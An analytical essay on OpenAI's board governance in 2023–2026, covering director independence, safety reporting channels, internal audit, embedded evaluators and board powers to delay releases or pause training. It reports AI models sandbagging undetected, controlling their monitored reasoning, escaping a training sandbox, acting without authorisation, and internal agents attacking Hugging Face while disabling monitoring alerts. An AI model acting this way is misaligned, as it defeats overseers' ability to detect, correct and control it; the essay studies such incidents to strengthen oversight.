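Directors' public criticism, and the chief executive's reaction to it, provides another kind of evidence about independence. OpenAI has had two prominent cases.

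In October 2023 Toner and two Georgetown colleagues, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They proposed costly signals, which are actions that would be damaging for someone who did not mean them. As an example, they praised Anthropic for holding back its Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. They wrote that this showed a desire to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have provoked. The passage was a small part of a long paper, but it compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a direct competitor.

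Altman objected to the paper. In an email to colleagues, later reported by the New York Times, he said he had reprimanded Toner and that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. He was particularly worried because the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She later said in an interview that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. In March 2024 Altman apologised for how he had treated a former director, whom he did not name, and said he could have acted "with more grace and care".

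Altman had a reasonable complaint. A regulator or rival can quote a director's criticism against the company, and under the startup rule Toner should have raised hers with him before making it public. But a reprimand treats a director as the chief executive's subordinate, when the board is supposed to supervise him. Removing her would also have given employees a three-to-two majority over the outside directors.

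Christiano's warnings in November 2026 were far more severe. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told a lecture audience in Toronto that "an AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them. He found the field's direction over the previous three to six months extremely alarming. A few days later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In September, he had estimated the risk of a loss of control at 4%. He had become more concerned partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

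He also told Patel that developers, including OpenAI, should stop improving their training algorithms "right now", because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If they later had to slow down for safety, a thief could use the stolen methods to overtake them. He said unsophisticated intruders had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that fixing the problem could take six to twelve months. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

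Some of Christiano's figures are easy to misread. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports his comparison of a takeover to a "coin flip", but he was describing a world in which developers build AI as fast as they can and in the easiest way. His estimate of 20% within a year covered wider damage from misaligned AI as well as a takeover.

Wilkins argues that Christiano undermines his own position by staying on the board of a company he considers dangerous. The criticism would be fair if his seat gave him no influence, but if he resigned, he would lose his votes on the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI could replace him with someone less worried. Whether he is right to stay depends on how he uses those votes, which outsiders cannot see.

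OpenAI's tolerance of such warnings suggests that its directors can speak more freely than in 2023, but there are other explanations. Christiano criticised the whole industry, whereas Toner's paper favoured a named rival. Altman had agreed in September 2026 that the industry needed to slow down. Christiano also threatens Altman's position less than Toner did, because he has no vote on the Group's board and OpenAI's outside directors no longer depend on a single seat. Christiano's independence would face a harder test if he persuaded the SSC to block a release that Altman wanted.

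## Getting safety information that the chief executive does not control

To persuade the SSC to block a release, Christiano would need evidence that the release is dangerous, and a chief executive who wants the release has little reason to supply it. In the friendly-boards model, a chief executive tells a strict board no more than he has to, and OpenAI's former directors say Altman treated them this way.

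### What OpenAI's former directors say Altman withheld

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner gave three examples of the board being uninformed or misinformed. She said it had no warning of ChatGPT's launch. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he claimed to be an independent director. Finally, she said he had misinformed them several times about the company's few formal safety processes. Hetzner reports that OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

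The ChatGPT example is the least serious on its own. OpenAI released the chatbot quietly, as a research preview, and few people foresaw its success, so Altman may not have thought it worth mentioning. The board could also have required management to notify it before any public release.

The fund bears on whether Altman was independent. OpenAI has said it put the fund in his name because this was the quickest way to start it, and that it always meant the arrangement to be temporary. He gave up control in 2024. He may have gained nothing from owning the fund, but the directors needed to know he owned it to judge that for themselves. A yearly written declaration of each director's financial interests would probably have revealed his ownership.

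The claim about safety processes is the most serious, because directors rely on that information when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, did not answer it directly. He said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject, and cited an independent review that found the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety, security or the pace of development. That finding about the directors' reasons does not establish whether Altman had told them the truth about safety.

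Toner made her claims in an interview, where nobody cross-examined her. The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI did not settle who was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

According to Toner, Altman had a harmless explanation for each incident, and the four directors who dismissed him took years to conclude that they could not believe him. Altman was the source of both the information and the explanations. A second source, such as the memos that Sutskever sent the outside directors in autumn 2023, makes it easier for directors to tell whether repeated incidents are accidents or a habit.

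A chief executive may also fail to tell the board something because he doesn't know it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which Bonta filed against the Foundation and the Group in November, states that by OpenAI's own account, it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that in October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A company spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports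 since the attack. Whoever is right about the law, even an honest chief executive could not have warned the board about an attack that the company's systems had missed. Directors therefore need to check the company's monitoring as well as what he tells them.

### A head of safety who answers to the board

If the head of safety reports only to the chief executive, the chief executive can overrule her without any director hearing of it. A board can change this by having her send her reports directly to its safety committee, while she continues to work with the chief executive every day. He might still choose her, but he would need the committee's approval to appoint or dismiss her. The committee would also set her pay, because a chief executive who controls her bonus can influence her without threatening her job.

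The rule should cover transfers as well as dismissals. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that in July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who led the team that tracked catastrophic risks from its models, to a job on AI reasoning. The company said he would still work on core safety questions, and it may have had good reasons. But if the rule covered only dismissals, a chief executive could make the same move without asking anyone.

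The chief executive could also leave the head of safety in place but deny her team resources. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of highly advanced AI, left in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and according to Hetzner, he had concluded that management would not give his team the resources it had promised. A board committee can guard against this by comparing what the safety team asked for each quarter with what it received.

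The best evidence on risk officers comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored about 70 listed American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The scores reflected factors such as whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

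These results support giving the head of safety more power, but they are weaker evidence about the reporting line itself, since the score mostly measures the officer's standing among managers and the strength of the committee. Cautious banks may also have appointed powerful risk officers and made safer loans, in which case the officers' power explains only part of the results. And a bank's risk officer can draw on decades of data on loan losses, while nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI.

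Chief executives can object that a head of safety who can report directly to the board will do so whenever she loses an argument. This is a real drawback, similar to Hoffman's complaint about directors who use up a founder's time. The board can limit it by giving her the right to inform directors but not a veto. In the invented company, she would tell the committee on Monday that the misuse tests needed six more weeks, and the directors would decide whether to act.

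### Private sessions

Directors can learn a lot by meeting without the chief executive. The New York Stock Exchange requires non-management directors of listed companies to hold such sessions regularly, but it does not require them to invite anyone from the safety team. The sessions require little beyond the directors' time and sometimes an outside expert's fee. The chair normally calls them, so they work best when the chair is independent of the chief executive.

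It is better for directors to hold a session without the chief executive at the end of every meeting, because if they hold one only when they are worried, the chief executive will know that they are. The head of safety might then get 20 minutes alone with the committee each quarter. Directors could usefully ask her what she would have written in her report if the chief executive had not read it first.

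These private sessions would end if a company followed Reaction Wheel's advice that founders should be present whenever directors get together. A chief executive can also weaken them by rehearsing the head of safety's answers with her or asking her afterwards what she said. If she expects either, she will probably say little that he has not already approved, so the sessions depend on her job being protected.

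### Internal audit

A head of safety assesses how dangerous a model is, but she can't be expected to find the faults in her own methods. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that developers should make finding those faults the job of an internal audit team, which examines how well the company manages its risks. The team is part of the company but independent of senior management, and it reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

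Many listed companies divide risk management into "three lines". The first line is the people who make the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists, such as a safety team, who support and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in either. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. In the invented company, the head of safety might report that misuse tests had found nothing serious so far, and an auditor might add that nobody had tested the method real attackers use most.

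Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests may mislead its directors. The company may not have tested for a particular danger. Laboratory results may not hold once customers use the model. The people who run the tests often helped to build the model, and they want to release it. Most tests measure only a model's behavior, so a model that could deceive its testers might behave well until the tests were over. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and question convenient interpretations. With enough technical skill, they could look for deception themselves.

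Auditors could also check whether the company obeys its own safety framework. Schuett notes that the frameworks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024 all included commitments to pause if safeguards were too weak. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause in all such cases. A pause is extremely expensive, so the people applying a framework have a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors can attend the meetings where that conclusion is reached, interview the staff involved and read the supporting documents.

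Studies of other industries link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher profits. There is no comparable evidence for AI because, as far as Schuett could tell from public information, no frontier developer had an internal audit team when he wrote. He also says it is hard to know whether an audit team would have changed anything at OpenAI in 2023.

Schuett sees three main limits to audits. First, they annoy people and take time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. Second, senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Third, the benefits depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests hiring some people from each field and training them in the other.

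A board can make it harder for the chief executive to control the audit team by appointing the team's head and approving its budget itself, though the money still comes from the company. The board must also decide which committee receives the team's reports. At OpenAI, a banker chairs the audit committee, so findings about model tests would be more useful to the Safety and Security Committee, where Kolter and Christiano could understand them.

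### Reports from staff

Ordinary researchers and engineers often see a problem before the head of safety does, but they may keep it to themselves out of loyalty or fear. Until 2024, a clause in OpenAI's exit agreements also gave departing employees a financial reason to stay silent, because anyone who criticised the company could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees published a letter complaining that people who wanted to raise concerns about AI had no whistleblower protection.

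California's SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel, but the company sets it up and pays for it, and management can weaken it without breaking any rule. If a lawyer who works for the chief executive summarises the reports, a specific warning may reach the board as a vague one. In a team of five, anonymity may give little protection, because the manager can guess who wrote the report. The law also requires quarterly reports to directors, but these may come too late for a release that is only days away.

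Schuett proposes internal audit as the contact for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but a research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her. She would trust auditors more than her own managers, and the company could worry less about its secrets because they would stay inside it. The auditors could take the case to the board. Directors should be able to read her original report, not just a summary, and to question her if she agrees.

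### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, in a dispute about where legitimate reporting ends and misconduct begins. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

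All three researchers dispute the reasons they were given for their dismissal. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that he was accused of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

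Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their defence in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. They say an executive had given Wang access to the inbox for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by accident, and told the executive within minutes. They say Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and had discussed it with board members and senior executives. The researchers deny being the source of a press report about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. They also mention rumours about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

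OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, quoted by Financial Express, it alleged "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. It said it generally keeps employment matters private, and it gave no details of the alleged breach.

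Outsiders can't determine who is right. The researchers have their reputations to defend, and OpenAI has a reason to deny punishing people who exposed its failures. A developer also has to protect its secrets from the kind of theft Christiano warned about. But if OpenAI withheld the details even from the three, as they say, they had no chance to answer the accusation.

The SSC is in a better position to find out, because it could ask for the investigation file and interview the three researchers without their former managers present. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's statement mentions a review by the committee before the dismissals. A board could require such a review before the company dismisses anyone who has recently reported a danger or worked with outside evaluators. The review need not protect someone who has leaked secrets, and it would give the remaining staff a reason to believe the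 company's account.

The case also shows a weakness in relying on the head of safety. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. A head of safety who reports to the board is still a manager, and her staff may need a way to reach directors without going through her.

The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would help whichever side is right. If the three broke a clear rule, other employees need to know it. If the rules were still changing during the investigation, as the letter claims, staff will avoid outsiders altogether unless OpenAI writes them down.

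### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to some of its internal systems. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving such evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies have since agreed to very different terms.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with the outside evaluator METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly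 object to them without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators start with less access and may need approval to publish. NDTV also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test models or the methods developers use to test them, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works.

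| Evaluator | Developer | Main task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Covers only that run for now |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | OpenAI chooses which employees it may interview |
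| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators at OpenAI can still learn a great deal. Apollo has six people there for four months and will publish two reports. But according to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell its team unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. NPR's story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) explains that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, the team must involve the company before they discuss anything of substance. The story quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that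 none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees notice what outsiders miss.

Critics see this as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve individual evaluators and set different terms for each organisation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to interview other employees. The three dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their departure to drop METR. OpenAI kept METR but gave it a narrower task than METR had proposed.

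Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms most useful to a director. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment during the six-week pilot but pays Transluce nothing. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff involved and decides what they can see, and Transluce describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. The directors will therefore see findings about internal models that the public will not. Because the findings are about OpenAI's own tests, the committee could also use them to judge how far to trust the results it normally gets from management.

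None of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, as thezvi points out. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to covering this. But management chooses the evaluators at both companies, and an evaluator that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to soften its criticism. A board could hire its own evaluator, pay the fee from its own budget and agree on the questions in advance. The company would still supply the money and the access, but management could not quietly end the contract after a bad report.

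More access may give outside investigators more material than they can review themselves. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent a total of six days on site for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Directors should ask how much of the analysis behind a report a person has checked.

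### What a director should know without asking him

A director doesn't need to use every channel for every decision, but before a major release or training run, she should be able to answer these questions from sources other than the chief executive.

- Which important tests are unfinished, and who decided that the company could go ahead without them? The head of safety should tell her.
- Did anyone qualified to judge the model object to the decision, and what was the reason? She can ask in a private session.
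- What did the safety team request in the past quarter, and what did it receive?
- What has gone wrong since the last meeting, and did the company notice before outsiders did?
- When did someone outside the safety team last test whether the monitoring works, including against a model that tries to evade it? Internal audit should know.
- Which safety staff have left, moved or lost their jobs, and do their accounts match management's?
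- What did outside evaluators ask to see and not get, and what did the company remove from their reports?

She should then put some of the same questions to the chief executive. If his answers match, she has a better reason to trust him than his record of successful launches. If they don't, she should ask him to explain the difference before concluding that he misled her, because the other source may be wrong.

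## Deciding on releases and training runs without dismissing anyone

A director may find that the chief executive's answers match everyone else's and continue to trust him, but still conclude that a model is not ready. Hoffman's traffic light does not cover this case, but a board has several powers between advice and dismissal. It can ask for a delay, attach conditions to a release, reverse a decision managers have already made, stop a release, or stop a training run. These powers are useful only if the directors have agreed beforehand when to use them, have time to read the evidence, and know who decides.

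### From a short delay to a stopped training run

Asking for a delay is the mildest of these powers, and it needs no vote if the chief executive agrees. In the invented company, the directors could ask him to delay Friday's model until the misuse tests are finished. They should specify which tests, who will judge the results and when the board will review them. Otherwise he may decide after a week that the tests have gone far enough, or the head of safety may keep adding new ones.

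A director who would not vote to block a release may still vote to delay it. In the earlier example, a director loyal to shareholders approved a release worth $10bn to the company, although it carried an expected loss of $5bn for the company and $55bn for everyone. Suppose a six-week delay would cost $1bn in sales but let testers remove half the danger. The company's expected loss would fall by $2.5bn, so even this director should vote for the delay. If testers could remove only a tenth of the danger, the company's expected loss would fall by just $0.5bn, less than the $1bn in lost sales. She would then oppose the delay, even though it would reduce the expected loss for everyone together by $5.5bn.

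Conditions on a release let the model ship but limit who can use it or what it will do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026, giving only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. After the launch, someone has to check that the company is keeping to the conditions, and the board must be able to withdraw the model if it isn't. Conditions are therefore of little use for a model that anyone can download.

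To reverse a management decision, directors have to hear of it before it takes effect. If managers decide on Thursday evening to launch on Friday morning, the board has no practical chance to use its right to overrule them. A simple remedy is to require a minimum wait between the directors' receipt of the safety report and the launch. With a ten-day wait, if the report arrived on a Monday, the company could launch no earlier than Thursday of the following week.

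Stopping a release outright takes a formal vote, so it matters what happens in a tie. Suppose a four-member safety committee splits evenly. The model ships if the committee must vote to block a launch, but not if it must vote to approve one. Requiring approval also prevents managers from winning by default when a member is travelling or the committee can't meet in time.

Training runs are the hardest for a board to stop, because a danger can appear at any hour and no board can meet within minutes. OpenAI adopted a rule for such cases in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When its monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams, which include no directors, can't establish within 30 minutes that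 it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

This division of work is sensible as long as the directors approve the rule and keep the decision to restart for themselves. An unnecessary pause wastes money and time, but the company can undo it, whereas a mistaken restart can harm outsiders again. The directors also usually have time to think before a restart, since the danger has stopped for the moment.

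Someone must also be able to stop the run in practice. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until 2026, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* in Tom's Hardware. Directors who rely on such a switch should ask when somebody last tested it.

### How OpenAI's committee acquired its powers

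OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after Altman's return. It sets out how the company rates its models' dangers and what it must do at each level. An internal advisory group would send its recommendations to management and the board at the same time. Management would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems* notes that it was unclear whether the board would ever do so.

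Sending the recommendations to managers and directors at the same time was a useful protection, because managers could not soften them before the directors saw them. The framework also set separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further, which the blogger thezvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. But the framework did not make any particular director responsible for using the board's power.

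In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Taylor chaired it, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. It had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board, which would decide what to do with them. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on the safety of projects he ran. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June.

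Altman left the committee that September and Kolter became its chair. Fortune (2024) described the change as a large increase in the committee's powers, from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches. OpenAI's own wording, which Jay Peters quoted in The Verge, was less definite. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", including the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This did not make clear whether the committee could delay a launch if the rest of the board disagreed.

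The agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 largely removed the doubt by giving the committee the power to halt a release. But Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter told the press the agreements mostly confirmed authority his committee already had. If he is right, the committee has been able to stop a launch since September 2024.

An internal Safety Advisory Group normally evaluates models and reports to both OpenAI's leaders and the committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of several developers' policies. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document's risk process covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a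 model gets around oversight. Such risks became urgent in July 2026, when agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face.

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI made several decisions of the kind the committee exists to oversee. The public record shows who explained these decisions, but not whether the committee made any of them, approved them in advance or only heard about them afterwards.

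| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who explained it in public |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | The company |
| 18 August | Announce a two-week pause in part of training, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | Altman and the company |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | The company |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | Brockman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki |
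| Late September | Pause training of the most advanced models | The company |
| 28 September | Announce that GPT-6.1 Astra will not be released as planned | The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain |
| 1 October | Resume training | The company, later joined by Brockman |
| 17 November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | The company |

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be extremely good at hacking. OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for release.

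Altman announced this pause himself, writing "We have paused some frontier RL training" in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). He added that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety work. The post makes it likely that management at least proposed the pause, but a chief executive would probably also announce one his board had demanded.

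The restart on 28 August is a better test of the committee. Three weeks had passed since OpenAI raised the possibility of critical capabilities, so the directors had time to read the evidence, and the restart exposed outsiders to whatever risk remained. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that "we restarted" the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but does not identify who judged them sufficient.

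On 20 September a model in training escaped the closed environment OpenAI had built for it, and the company paused again. That date comes from OpenAI's own post. A wire report in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which would be the day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents search its systems for weaknesses. They found flaws in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

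OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without giving its most advanced models in training live internet access. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. The committee should have wanted this information, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since a flaw in one system need not endanger a training run in another.

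OpenAI now prepares a safety case before it decides whether frontier training can proceed, according to a company post quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). This is an improvement for directors, who can question a safety case or send it to an outside expert. But someone still has to accept or reject it, and OpenAI's post again identifies the decision-maker only as "we".

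### Releasing one Astra, shelving the next

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September because it believed the safeguards were sufficient, even though it had concluded that the model met its Critical threshold for hacking. A model meets that threshold if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The 2023 framework had ruled out releasing any model that posed a high risk after safeguards, so OpenAI did not simply abandon that rule by releasing a model it had rated Critical. But the change of rating shows how much depends on the people who judge the safeguards, because two competent reviewers could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether the company has contained it.

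The evidence on Astra's safety was mixed. OpenAI tested whether its models would try to break into surrounding security systems instead of doing an assigned task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing.

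Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests. The company warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. A director would have wanted to read that before 3 September, because the case for releasing Astra relied partly on tests that found no failures.

Brockman and Pachocki spoke for the release on a call with reporters. Pachocki said OpenAI had to be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it lacked confidence in safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. It is unknown whether the committee approved the release and, if so, whether it asked for the limits on access.

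OpenAI withheld the next version less than a month later. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's tendency to act without authorisation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports the delay as the company's own choice.

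This decision came from staff and management, and its origin is publicly clearer than that of any of the other decisions. The public explanation does not attribute it to Christiano, who joined the SSC the same month. The committee may still have endorsed the decision, or management may have expected the committee to object.

Toner, the former director, called the delay a good decision in an interview published in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She doubted whether the public could rely on any developer to be equally careful with a competitor close behind. Her doubt is reasonable, because one delay is little evidence of what the same managers would do if they might lose their lead by waiting.

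OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both are reasons for managers to want a launch, but neither is evidence that they compromised on safety. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasised better results in professional work at lower prices.

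InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model was also OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of further AI. Christiano considers this one of the most serious dangers, so the committee had a strong reason to examine the release. The public record does not show whether it did, or how Christiano voted if there was a vote.

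Not For Private Gain argues that the nonprofit must answer for the Hugging Face incident, whoever made the individual choices. How to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume training are safety and security decisions, and the nonprofit kept full control over those in the restructuring. The group is right about responsibility, but the public can't hold the committee to account for decisions the committee may never have seen. After each major release or restart of training, OpenAI could publish a short statement, without revealing any trade secrets, that gave the date the committee received the evidence, whether it approved, and whether it asked for changes.

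### Disagreement among OpenAI's leaders

If OpenAI's leaders disagree about a release, the committee's directors can hear the arguments for and against it from people who know the model well. Otherwise, the directors have to look for the counterarguments elsewhere.

There are signs of division. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* links Brockman to a dispute over safety. It also reports that in August he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at the company was coming to an end, which suggests he has considerable power over the commercial side. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that safety had to become the top priority, so the headline should not be read as showing that he wants less caution than his colleagues.

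In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assesses catastrophic risks under the Preparedness Framework. A company spokesperson denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. On the company's account, one manager would be responsible for the evidence the SSC receives, but the evidence would also pass through that manager before it reached the directors.

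Robinson's criticism is broader. He thinks OpenAI fixes problems only after they occur, and that developers should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where no single fault or human error should be able to cause a disaster. He was not one of the company's leaders and was explaining why he had left, but he had worked there for more than three years. The August pause fits his description, since OpenAI tightened its rules after the attack on Hugging Face. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well, because the company acted before customers could use the model.

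### Boards in other developers' safety policies

Most developers' policies give directors a smaller role than OpenAI's does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies. All three set conditions for halting development, but the companies only intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for escalating high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Escalation does not mean that either body decides the case, and the trustees can't stop a launch themselves. The directors' own judgment has become more important since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards are too weak. Directors could previously insist that the company keep that pledge, but now they may have to argue for each pause on its merits.

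Under Google's policy, managers make the decision. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a body such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council or the Google Trust & Compliance Council reviews and approves the response plan. These councils may include experts, and they can probably meet faster than Alphabet's board. But they are part of the company they are judging, and the policy does not require them to refer the matter to outside directors.

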